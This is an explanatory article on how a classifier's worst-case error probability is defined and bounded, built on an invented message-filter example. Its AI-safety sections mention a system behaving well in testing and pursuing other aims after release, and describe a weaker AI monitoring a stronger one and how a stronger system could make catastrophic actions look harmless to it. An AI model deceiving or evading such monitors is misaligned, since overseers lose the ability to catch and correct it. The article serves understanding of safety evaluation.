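# Worst-case error probability of classifiers: how it is defined and how it is estimated

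## What a worst-case error probability is

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include a spam filter and a program that labels scans "tumour" or "no tumour". The worst-case error probability of a classifier is the highest probability, over all the inputs it might receive, that its label is wrong. People more often quote accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier can have excellent accuracy and still get a particular input wrong more often than right, as long as that input is rare.

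Making this precise takes a few definitions. The *specification* is the rule that says, for each input, which outputs count as correct. The *input domain*, written $X$, is the set of inputs that the claim covers. Now fix one input $x$ and run the system on it many times. The *pointwise error* $p(x)$ is the probability that the output violates the specification. If $S(x)$ is the set of correct outputs for $x$, and $f(x)$ is whatever the system happens to output, then

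$$p(x) = \Pr[f(x) \notin S(x)].$$

Unless something varies between runs, this probability is either 0 or 1. In a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a text word by word), the output usually varies, because the program computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. Randomness can also come from other sources. *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees* (Sammut, 2025) uses the term "pointwise error probability" for a classifier whose answer never varies, where the correct label is random.

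The *average error* needs a further ingredient, a distribution $D$ that says how often each input turns up. It is the mean of the pointwise errors under that distribution:

$$\text{average error} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)].$$

The *worst-case error probability* does without $D$:

$$\text{worst-case error probability} = \sup_{x \in X} p(x).$$

Here "sup" stands for supremum, or least upper bound, which is the smallest number that no $p(x)$ exceeds. With finitely many inputs, it is the largest $p(x)$. If there are infinitely many, the supremum can be a number that the values approach but never reach. For example, if the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and input $n$ has pointwise error $0.6 - 0.1/n$, the supremum is 0.6 even though no input has that error.

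The average is the standard measure in textbooks. *Classification with guaranteed probability of error* (Campi, 2010) defines it in the usual way. Inputs follow a probability distribution, and the classifier's "probability of error" is the probability of the set of inputs on which its label differs from the true label. In Campi's basic set-up, neither the classifier's answer nor the true label is random, so each $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The supremum is then a very coarse measure, because it is 0 if the classifier is right on the whole domain and 1 if it gets a single input wrong.

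### An example with four kinds of message

Suppose a language model labels messages "allowed" or "not allowed" according to a written policy. It samples its answers, so the same message can get different labels on different runs. Suppose also that there are four kinds of message, and that all messages of one kind have the same pointwise error. The figures are invented.

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Pointwise error | Share × error |
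|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.000900 |
| Full of slang | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.000900 |
| Mixing several languages | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 0.000495 |
| In a home-made code | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.000060 |

The last column adds up to 0.002355, so the average error is about 0.0024, or roughly one wrong label in 425 messages. The worst-case error probability is 0.60, for coded messages, which the model mislabels more often than a coin flip would.

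The coded messages contribute only about 2.5% of the average error, so the average hardly responds to them. It would be 0.0023 if the model got every coded message right and 0.0024 if it got every one wrong. Suppose an engineer retrains the model, which halves the error on plain messages to 0.0005 but raises the error on coded messages from 0.60 to 1. The average falls by about 17%, to 0.0019. Anyone who picks models by average error will pick the new one, although it gets every coded message wrong.

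The average error also depends on how common each kind of message is. If coded messages grew to a tenth of the traffic, and the other kinds shrank in proportion, the average error would be 0.062, about 26 times what it was, with no change to the model. The worst case would still be 0.60. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, starts from this weakness, that accuracy is an average over a distribution of inputs and guarantees nothing about any fixed input.

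The supremum has a weakness too, because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. If nobody ever sends a coded message, the figure of 0.60 is correct but harmless. Removing coded messages from the input domain lowers the worst case to 0.05, so a worst-case figure means little unless the reader knows which domain it covers.

### Older forms of the same measure

Several fields arrived at this quantity long before anyone worried about language models.

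In statistics, the worst-case probability of a false rejection is called the *size* of a test. A test uses random data to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, and the hypothesis usually covers many possible states of the world, each with its own probability of a false rejection. Lehmann and Romano's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* defines the size as the supremum of that probability over every state in which the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis for the message filter is "this message is allowed" and the label "not allowed" counts as rejection, the size is the worst-case error probability over the allowed messages only. The theory treats the opposite error, letting a forbidden message through, separately because the two errors often differ greatly in how much harm they do.

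Abraham Wald made the contrast between average and worst case part of a general theory of decisions. His 1939 paper already had loss functions, risk functions and minimax rules, according to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, and *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gave the full treatment. The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss plus the cost of gathering data. If that cost is zero, and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of error. If we know how likely each state of the world is, we can choose the rule with the lowest average risk. A minimax rule instead has the lowest supremum of the risk over all states, and Wald thought it a reasonable choice, in general, when those likelihoods are unknown or do not exist. The operator of a message filter is in much the same position if they cannot say what people will send next year.

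Wald also points out that a distribution with all its weight on one state gives an average risk equal to the risk in that state. For a classifier, the worst-case error probability is therefore the highest average error that any distribution over $X$ could produce, so a bound on it also bounds the average error under every such distribution.

Information theory uses the same two measures. A code turns each of a set of messages into a codeword, a noisy channel corrupts it, and a decoder guesses which message was sent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding*, lecture notes from 2016, defines both the average error probability over messages and the maximum, which is the stricter criterion because a limit on it applies to every codeword. According to the notes, randomness can help under the maximum criterion but never under the average one. For example, suppose there are two messages and the channel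 destroys all information about which was sent. A decoder that always guesses the first message has error probabilities of 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5 and its maximum is 1. A decoder that flips a coin has the same average, but its maximum is 0.5.

Code designers can also limit the maximum error probability by discarding codewords, whereas a filter's operator cannot choose which messages exist. Fewer than half of the codewords can have an error probability above twice the average, so discarding the worse half leaves a code whose maximum is at most twice the old average. Each remaining codeword then carries one less bit of information.

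The most closely related concept is probably the complexity class BPP, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve efficiently. The textbook chapter *Modeling randomized computation* requires such an algorithm to be correct with probability at least 2/3 on every possible input, where the probability is over the algorithm's own coin flips and not over the choice of input. Its worst-case error probability is therefore at most 1/3, and the randomness is in the output, as in the message filter. An algorithm that was right on 99.99% of inputs but wrong 60% of the time on the rest would not qualify. The 2/3 is a convention, since running the algorithm repeatedly and taking a majority vote can bring the probability of a correct answer arbitrarily close to 1.

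### Why AI safety researchers took it up

Computer scientists call a problem hard if some of its instances are hard, even when most are easy. Machine learning has traditionally focused on average performance instead. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) puts classical supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, at the average-case end of the spectrum, and adversarial machine learning and robust optimization near the worst-case end. Average performance is the right measure for many products, such as a photo album, which is still good if it mislabels one dog in 400.

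Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2018 that this stops being true once systems are powerful enough. If such a system fails catastrophically, it may quickly do irreversible damage. Good average performance on the training distribution (the mix of inputs the system learned from) is not enough, because the system may later meet a different mix, or may still fail with small probability. Even then, it must never fail too badly. Christiano considered the difficulty of achieving this one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing machine-learning methods might be impossible.

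The argument depends on irreversibility. An average lets many good outcomes offset a bad one, which is reasonable when the harm from the bad one is bounded. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting method whose running time can grow with the square of the length of the list. Programmers accept the poor worst case because Quicksort's typical performance is excellent and an unlucky list only takes longer to sort. *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* gives the example of an AI assistant that is safe in general. It would be catastrophic if the assistant ever suggested an action that led to needless large-scale harm, and no number of helpful answers would make up for it.

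Christiano's goal was a model that never gives an output that a competent overseer would judge catastrophic. This covers failures in which a system applies its abilities to something actively harmful, but not ordinary incompetence. Where losses come in degrees, Wald's framework can accommodate this goal by letting the statistician choose a threshold and count every loss below it as 0 and every loss at or above it as 1. With a high threshold, most of the message filter's mistakes no longer count as errors, and its worst-case error probability may be far below 0.60. This makes the requirement more realistic, but someone then has to specify which outputs are catastrophic.

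Another reason to consider the worst case is that an average assumes inputs arise independently of the classifier's weak spots, which may be false. *The Alignment Trap* argues that a highly capable system with misaligned goals will seek out edge cases, which turns "every deployment into a worst-case scenario". That is too strong as a general claim, because it assumes both that the system has misaligned goals and that it has some influence over which situations arise. The filter can face worst-case inputs without either assumption, because people who want to send a forbidden message will reword it until it gets through. Once they discover that codes work, the share of 0.0001 no longer describes the traffic. The paper also raises the possibility that a system behaves well during testing and pursues other aims only in particular circumstances after release. An average over test inputs would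 then leave out the inputs that trigger this behavior.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Anyone with the table could read the worst case from it, but in practice nobody has the table. One can instead try to make two quite different kinds of statement.

The worst-case error probability is at least as large as any *lower bound* on it and no larger than any *upper bound*. A single input can establish a lower bound. If a model mislabels one coded message 60% of the time, its worst-case error probability is at least 0.60, regardless of how often it mislabels other messages. Establishing an upper bound requires an argument that covers every input in the domain, including inputs nobody has thought of.

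Suppose a tester draws 1,000 messages at random from the traffic and even learns the exact pointwise error of each. The chance that the sample contains at least one coded message is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. So about nine times in ten, the highest pointwise error the tester sees is 0.05. The tester can then correctly conclude that the worst case is at least 0.05, but the same 1,000 messages also seem to support the false conclusion that it is at most 0.05.

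Statisticians call the supremum the size of a test. The level of significance, in Lehmann and Romano, is a number chosen in advance that the size must not exceed. The level is easy to enforce for a textbook test because a formula gives the probability of rejection in every state of the world, but there is no comparable formula for $p(x)$ for a large neural network.

If the highest error probability a search has found is 0.05, the tester knows only that the worst case lies between 0.05 and 1. More searching can raise the lower end of that range but can't reduce the upper end, and progress can be slow. In a simple model offered by Christiano, finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so a year of searching turns up about two dozen failures and a thousand years only about ten more. Deployment involves far more inputs than any test, so it will keep exposing other failures.

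## Choosing the specification, the inputs and the source of chance

The message filter's worst-case error probability of 0.60 depends on three choices assumed in the table: the filter samples its answers, the policy gives every message exactly one correct label, and the input domain includes coded messages. Changing any one of these can change the figure to 0.05 or 1 without retraining the model.

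### What is random

Suppose the operator turns sampling off, so that the filter always gives the label the model assigns the higher probability. The filter now gets every coded message wrong, because the wrong label has probability 0.60 on those messages. It gets every other message right. The average error falls from about 0.0024 to 0.0001, while the worst-case error probability rises from 0.60 to 1.

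As in Campi's set-up, a deterministic classifier with a deterministic specification can only have a worst-case error probability of 0 or 1, so a classifier that fails on one input in a trillion gets the same value as one that fails on all of them. Any upper bound below 1 therefore implies that the classifier is never wrong. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) treats a deterministic classifier as a randomized one that puts all its probability on a single function. The definition therefore still applies, but the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong is more informative.

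A language model's output for the same input can vary even with sampling off (temperature zero), when the model picks the highest-scoring token, a word or piece of a word, at each step. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers, which changes the rounding. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all places where the two highest scores were almost tied. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. A tester who sends messages one at a time could therefore correctly report that a filter is deterministic, even though its labels occasionally vary for users whose messages share a batch with other people's. Engineers can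 remove the effect, but doing so reduces throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, with throughput about 61.5% lower.

$p(x)$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if something is random. There are four common sources of randomness, and the meaning of the supremum depends on which one is used.

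| Source of chance | What one repeats to measure $p(x)$ | What the supremum describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled output | The same model on the same input, with fresh random draws | The input on which this model is least reliable |
| Noise on the input | The same model on randomly disturbed versions of the input | The input that random disturbance most often spoils |
| Training run | Training from scratch, then testing each new model on the input | The input that the training method most often gets wrong |
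| True label | Looking up the answer in many cases that share the same input | The input on which the model's answer most often turns out wrong |

The filter's 0.60 uses sampled outputs. *Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) defines the worst-case error in the same way, for a random machine that classifies data points with fixed true labels. The 0.60 figure applies to one model and assumes that whoever chooses the input doesn't know the random draws. On a computer, these draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined by its starting state. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a model's output is a deterministic function of that state, the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment. A sender who knew the state could wait until a coded message was certain to get through.

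When random noise is added to the input, even a deterministic classifier can have an error probability $p(x)$ between 0 and 1. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of probability, measuring how often a small random disturbance to an input leads to a wrong label. For example, a deterministic filter might label a message correctly as typed but mislabel 3% of the versions with one random typo. That 3% describes the risk from accidental typos, whereas a sender who keeps trying typos until one works needs only one mislabeled version.

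Training is also random. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the initial weights, the order of the training data and random regularisation (such as randomly switching off parts of the network) as separate sources of chance. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) adds the training sample itself, since different data would have produced a different model. Models of nearly equal accuracy can contradict each other about the same person, which *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language-model training runs, therefore measures how much models from different runs agree on individual answers as well as how accurate they are.

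A probability over training runs can be very misleading about a single model. Suppose there are 1,000 possible messages, and each training run produces a deterministic filter that gets exactly one of them wrong, with every message equally likely to be the one. Then $p(x)$ is 0.001 for every message, so the supremum is also 0.001. But each resulting filter has a worst-case error probability of 1, because it always gets the same message wrong. The 0.001 is correct only if the message is chosen without any information about how the training run turned out.

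### Which outputs count as correct

Defining the supremum requires a correct label for every input in the domain, while a test set might supply only 10,000. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) includes in its formal model an "oracle", such as a human, who supplies the correct label for any input, because some properties, such as whether an image shows a panda, have no mathematical formula. The filter's operator could define the correct label as the one that at least two of three trained reviewers would choose. This definition covers every message, including those no reviewer will ever see, but checking a message's label takes three people's time.

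Researchers who study small changes to inputs often save work by giving an altered input the label of the original. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, note that existing studies do this because the altered input's true label is sometimes unknown. The rule is reasonable for an image in which every pixel has changed imperceptibly, but it is risky for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a message.

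The reviewers may also disagree because the policy is ambiguous. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to label comments "toxic" or "safe" that doesn't mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is safe if only literal insults are toxic, and toxic if sarcastic attacks count as well. If a classifier answers "toxic" with probability $\pi$, its error probability is $\pi$ on the literal reading and $1-\pi$ on the other. One of these is at least 1/2, so if the domain contains even one such comment, no classifier can have a worst-case error probability below 1/2 under both readings. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses the same switch from $\pi$ to $1-\pi$ in a proof about randomized classifiers.

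Anahtarci proves a corresponding result for average error. If a learner's training labels carry no information about which reading is intended, its average error under the least favorable reading is at least half the share of ambiguous inputs. If 4% of comments are ambiguous, this error is at least 2%, and more labels from the same source don't reduce that lower bound. However, Anahtarci measures ambiguity by a language model's label probabilities, so a positive lower bound doesn't establish that people would find the instruction ambiguous. In a test on one model, one wording of a task gave a positive lower bound and a paraphrase gave zero.

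The operator can settle such cases by choosing one reading, or by letting $S(x)$ contain both labels. Enlarging $S(x)$ can lower $p(x)$ but never raise it, and $p(x)$ is 0 when every label is acceptable. If the policy accepted either label for coded messages, the filter's worst case would fall to 0.05. That figure would be correct, but it would not measure how the filter treats coded messages.

A specification that forbids only catastrophic outputs enlarges $S(x)$ much further. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, takes this approach in *Estimating tail risk in neural networks*. The paper defines catastrophic behavior as behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, whereas a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense. A "catastrophe detector" would judge whether each output is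 catastrophic, and $S(x)$ would be the set of outputs it does not flag.

The group wrote that it didn't yet know how to build a detector with the properties it wanted. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine what the stronger one proposes. The weaker system would get more time, could question the stronger one and look for inconsistencies, could run its own experiments, and could flag whatever it failed to understand. The document describes two ways in which this might fail:

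- The stronger system might propose a catastrophic action that the weaker one doesn't recognize. If the weaker system has at least a small chance of catching such actions, the estimates are poor but can still expose a system that is only pretending to be safe. If it has no chance, and the stronger system knows this, a dangerous system can look harmless.
- The weaker system might raise false alarms, perhaps on odd outputs that fool it in the way that altered images fool image classifiers. If even harmless systems trigger enough of them, the alarms no longer separate harmless systems from dangerous ones.

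Because of these weaknesses, a bound on the detector's alarms does not by itself bound the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a system triggers the detector with probability at most one in a million on every input. The probability of a real catastrophe is then at most one in a million plus the probability of a catastrophe that the detector misses, and this second probability cannot be estimated from the alarms. The group hopes to improve detectors by distinguishing outputs that look harmless because they are harmless from outputs that the system selected to look harmless. It has given this less priority than estimation because it thinks a good estimation method is harder to find.

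### When the correct label is itself random

Sometimes the input doesn't determine the answer. Zhang and Sun show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind, and no amount of training would reveal which. Let $\eta$ be the probability, given the input, that the correct label is "dog", and let the classifier independently answer "dog" with probability $q$. Then

$$p(x) = q(1-\eta) + (1-q)\eta.$$

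This is a straight line in $q$, so its minimum is either $\eta$, at $q = 0$, or $1-\eta$, at $q = 1$. The smaller of these is the *Bayes error* at $x$, and no classifier can have a lower error probability there. With more than two labels, the Bayes error at $x$ is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label.

When $\eta = 1/2$, the formula gives $p(x) = 1/2$ for every $q$. If $\eta$ varies continuously with the input, and "cat" is likelier on one side of a boundary and "dog" on the other, then $\eta$ equals 1/2 on the boundary. Every classifier therefore has a worst-case error probability of at least 1/2 on that domain. If ten labels are equally likely at some input, the minimum is 0.9. The supremum of $p(x)$ may then reflect the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the classifier. One alternative is to subtract the Bayes error at each $x$ from $p(x)$ and take the supremum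 of the difference, which is 0 for a classifier that always picks the likeliest label.

Most research on Bayes error concerns its average over a distribution, which *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes as the irreducible part of the error rate. Researchers can estimate this average by asking many annotators to label each input and recording the share who choose each label. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that if a model's test score approaches or beats the limit, the model may have been trained on the test set. Such estimates treat disagreement among annotators as randomness in the correct label, which is fair for the photograph but not for the sarcastic comment, where a clearer instruction would end the disagreement.

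Zhang and Sun calculate the limit that label randomness puts on robust accuracy, the share of examples for which a classifier gives the right label throughout a small neighbourhood of the input. If the same input can have different labels, any classifier will be wrong on some examples. The limit is lower still because the classifier must give one label throughout each neighbourhood, even near the boundary between classes. On Moons, an artificial two-class dataset, the average Bayes error is 8.54%, but at least 14.28% of examples can't be robust. Robust accuracy there is therefore at most 85.72%, and a network trained for robustness reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they calculate a limit of 67.49%, while the best proven robust accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

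The Moons result is more convincing because a formula defines that distribution. Zhang and Sun had to estimate the CIFAR-10 distribution from a sample of images, each consisting of 3,072 numbers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also reports a network that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images, with changes up to four times as large. Surviving an attack doesn't prove robustness, but 73.71% is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 67.49%.

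The limit on robust accuracy is much higher if robustness only has to hold for most small changes. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, let up to 10% of random changes alter the label. This raised the calculated limit on their image datasets by more than 27%, to nearly the limit for ordinary accuracy.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, are also more optimistic. They compare the best ordinary classifier with the best one against an adversary who can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$. If classifiers can have any shape and the data meet certain regularity conditions, the two boundaries lie within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or to $\varepsilon$ if the ordinary boundary is smooth, so a small amount of robustness moves the boundary only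 slightly. Learning such a classifier from data may be harder, because their guarantee for finite samples requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten dimensions, that number is above $10^{15}$, up to a constant factor. An input with $\eta = 1/2$ has an error probability of 1/2 wherever the boundary lies.

### Which inputs belong to the domain

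The widest domain is everything the computer will accept. There are about $10^{2408}$ messages of exactly 1,000 bytes, and nearly all of them are gibberish. *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* notes that a uniform distribution over all inputs must include any catastrophic inputs that exist, but that those catastrophic inputs may be highly unrealistic.

A wide domain can also make a low worst case impossible. Hasegawa uses a standard inequality that applies to any two inputs $v$ and $v'$ with different correct labels:

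$$\text{worst-case error probability} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right).$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the system's output distributions on $v$ and $v'$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the filter reads only the first 500 characters of a message. Two messages that differ only after that point produce identical distributions, so if their correct labels differ, the worst-case error probability is at least 1/2, however good the model is. Limiting the domain to messages of at most 500 characters removes this problem.

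*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that if a coin-flipping classifier gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program, then some deterministic classifier is always right. The standard construction simulates the coin-flipping classifier on longer and longer sequences of flips, adds up the probability of each answer, and stops when one total passes 1/2. The wrong answer's total can't pass 1/2, because its probability is at most 1/3. But for some questions, such as whether a program will ever stop running, no algorithm is right about every program. A worst-case error probability of 1/3 or less over all programs is therefore unattainable for these questions. Whether a program stops within a million steps, however, can be decided without error by running it for that many steps.

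Operators usually want a narrower domain anyway. They might include only valid inputs, such as messages a person could read. Or they might specify an operating domain, the conditions under which they promise the system works, such as messages of up to 500 characters in English or Spanish. If a program can check these conditions, the operator can reject all other inputs before they reach the classifier.

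Research on robustness mostly uses neighbourhoods of known data, each containing every input within a small distance of a labelled one. The results are easy to misread as worst-case error probabilities. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines a measure for deterministic systems that takes the supremum of a 0-or-1 indicator of failure over each neighbourhood and averages the results over the data. If robust accuracy is 70%, 30% of the neighbourhoods contain a failure, so the worst-case error probability over all the neighbourhoods together is 1.

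Neighbourhoods can also contain inputs with no sensible label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, people also misclassified many of the altered CIFAR-10 images that the paper's best network had misclassified. One can remove meaningless inputs from $X$, or keep them and count any output as correct, so that $p(x) = 0$. The supremum is the same either way, provided some inputs remain after the removal, because an input with $p(x) = 0$ can't raise it. Keeping them can lower the average, because it adds zeros.

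Someone has to decide which inputs are meaningless, and that decision can hide important failures. A message in a home-made code looks like gibberish to a reviewer without the key. If the operator discards every input that reviewers can't read, the filter's worst-case error probability over the remaining inputs drops from 0.60 to 0.05, even though people who have the key can still use the code.

### Supremum and essential supremum

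Some theorems and algorithms use a slightly weaker quantity, the *essential supremum*. It is the smallest number that $p(x)$ exceeds only on a set of inputs with probability zero under $D$. Suppose the inputs are the real numbers from 0 to 1, $D$ is uniform, and $p(x)$ is 0.01 everywhere except at $x = 0.5$, where it is 1. The supremum is 1. The essential supremum is 0.01, because a uniform draw hits 0.5 with probability zero. Random sampling will therefore not find the bad point, but anyone who can choose the input can enter 0.5.

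On a real computer, the number of inputs of a given length is finite, so the supremum and the essential supremum are equal if $D$ gives each input positive probability. They can differ if $D$ gives some inputs zero probability. For example, if $D$ consists of last year's messages, the essential supremum excludes messages written in a code that people invented this year.

Robey and colleagues go further and ignore a set of inputs with total probability up to a chosen $\rho$. For the four kinds of message, their definition gives 0.60 for $\rho = 0$, 0.05 for $\rho = 0.0001$ and 0.01 for $\rho = 0.01$. Ignoring such a set makes sense if inputs arise by chance, but it offers little protection from people who look for the ignored inputs.

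### The example in full

The filter faces such people, so its claim should use the true supremum and keep coded messages in the domain. With all the choices written out, it might read as follows:

The input domain consists of every message of up to 500 characters that a reviewer can read, given the key to any code it uses. A label is correct if at least two of three trained reviewers, applying the written policy, would choose it. The model, its instructions and its sampling settings stay fixed. The only source of chance is the random draw that selects the label, which the sender can't predict. Under these conditions, the probability of an incorrect label has a supremum of 0.60 over the domain.

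## What a given value lets one conclude

If a classifier's worst-case error probability is known to be at most $\varepsilon$ for a stated domain, specification and source of chance, one can use short arguments to derive guarantees about other mixes of inputs, long periods of use, and tasks that call the classifier many times. But one can infer very little from this bound about how well the classifier serves an ordinary user.

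### Any mix of inputs

Wald's point about distributions with all their weight on one state can be written as an equation, in which $Q$ ranges over all distributions on the domain $X$:

$$\sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[p(x)] = \sup_{x \in X} p(x).$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for making decisions when the distribution of outcomes is uncertain, gives the same equation for losses in general. If every distribution on a set is possible, the worst-case expected loss equals the worst-case loss over individual points in the set.

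An operator with a worst-case bound $\varepsilon$ doesn't need to forecast the traffic, as long as all of it stays inside the domain. If a share $s$ of inputs comes from outside the domain, the classifier might get all of them wrong, and the average error could be as high as $(1-s)\varepsilon + s$. Suppose the message filter's domain excludes coded messages, so that $\varepsilon = 0.05$. While coded messages make up 0.0001 of the traffic, the average error is at most about 0.0501. If they grew to a tenth, that limit would rise to 0.145. The bound also stops applying if the engineer changes the model, its instructions or its sampling settings.

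### Repeated use

Now suppose people use the classifier $T$ times, with fresh random draws each time. Whoever supplies the inputs may study all the earlier outputs before choosing the next input. Whatever they choose is some $x$ in $X$, and the new draw is independent of everything that came before, so the chance of a failure on this use is $p(x)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance of no failure is then at least $1-\varepsilon$ on each use, given any history. Multiplying over all $T$ uses gives

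$$\Pr[\text{at least one failure}] \leq 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \leq T\varepsilon.$$

The expected number of failures is also at most $T\varepsilon$, because it is the sum of the chances of failure on each use.

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a million uses, the middle expression is about 0.63. A classifier whose error probability is at most one in a million on every input can therefore still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses, although the expected number of failures is at most one. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ is enough to keep the chance of any failure below 1%.

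Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, suggests that where any future failure is unacceptable, the probability of success on all of the next $n$ tasks is a more relevant measure than the usual rates of false alarms and correct detections. If the worst-case error probability is at most $\varepsilon$, this probability of success is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, whichever tasks come next.

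Choosing inputs adaptively doesn't weaken the guarantee. Past outputs can help a sender find the worst input, but the bound already allows for that input on every use. Retrying is still effective. If the worst-case error probability is 0.05, a sender who uses the worst input every time has a better than even chance of getting a wrong label within 14 attempts. If it is 0.60, the chance is 84% within two attempts.

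The argument fails if the randomness isn't drawn afresh for each attempt. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a training method always produces a deterministic filter with exactly one mistake among 1,000 messages, so that $p(x) = 0.001$ over training runs. A sender who tries each message in turn is certain to find the mistake within 1,000 attempts, whereas the formula for fresh draws gives a probability of 63%. If the sender then repeats the mislabeled message for the rest of the 1,000 attempts, the expected number of failures is about 500, compared with one under fresh draws.

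### Tasks made of many calls

A program may call a classifier many times during one task and use each answer to decide what to ask next. The argument for repeated use still applies, because it allows each input to depend on earlier outputs. So if a task makes at most $k$ calls and can fail only when some call fails, it fails with probability at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For 200 calls and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 18%. Lowering it to 1% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00005.

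Every input up to the first wrong answer must lie in the domain. Later inputs may lie outside it, since the task already counts as failed under the bound.

The bound can be very pessimistic for a task that tolerates individual errors. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a warning system that uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them, so it can still confirm a sign that it misses in one image. How much this helps depends on whether the misses are independent. The network is deterministic, so 12 identical images would be no better than one, and 12 images of the same sign in the same fog may be little better.

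### What does not follow

The bound's only implication for ordinary use is that the average error is at most $\varepsilon$. A filter with a worst-case error of 0.60 could have an average error of 0.60, or of 0.0024 like the filter in the example. An operator has to estimate the average error to predict the number of complaints next month.

The bound also doesn't measure how bad the failures are, because $p(x)$ counts a blocked birthday greeting and a delivered threat equally. Salako shows how misleading an error rate can be as a result. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 0.1, a missed threat has a loss of 1, and two classifiers both have an expected loss of 0.01 per message. If one makes only false alarms, it errs on 10% of messages, and if the other only misses threats, it errs on 1%. The second is more reliable, but each of its failures has ten times the loss. Salako proves that, in general,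 the most reliable classifiers with a given expected loss are those whose every failure has the largest possible loss. If no failure can have a loss greater than $M$, a worst-case bound of $\varepsilon$ limits the expected loss at any input to $\varepsilon M$. When losses differ widely, it is better to bound false alarms and missed threats separately.

Nor does a lower worst case make a classifier better for typical users. Compare the message filter with an invented alternative that mislabels every message with probability 0.03:

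| | Average error | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 0.0024 | 0.60 |
| Alternative filter | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The alternative makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on today's traffic but is one-twentieth as likely to mislabel a coded message. Its average error would be lower only if coded messages made up more than about 4.6% of the traffic.

Real classifiers show similar reversals. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. An ordinary network labeled 94.85% of unaltered test images correctly, but none after a standard suite of attacks had made small changes to them. One method of adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 83.34% but raised accuracy under attack to 48.99%. These figures compare average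 accuracy with accuracy in the worst case within a small neighborhood of each image. Over the whole test set, both networks have a worst-case error probability of 1, because each mislabels at least one image.

It is easy to adopt a change that improves the average but makes the worst case worse. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) considers AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools, and calls a change reliable if it raises the expected reward over the tasks that users bring. Its main validation rule also limits the mean shift in performance on tasks the agent used to handle well, but performance on a rare task could still collapse without exceeding that limit.

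### Averages over expected use

Reliability engineers usually deliberately use an average. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier's "probability of misclassification per random input", where inputs follow the *operational profile*, a distribution that describes how people will use the system. For a deterministic classifier, this is the average error with the operational profile as $D$. It extends the probability of failure on demand, which engineers already use for conventional systems.

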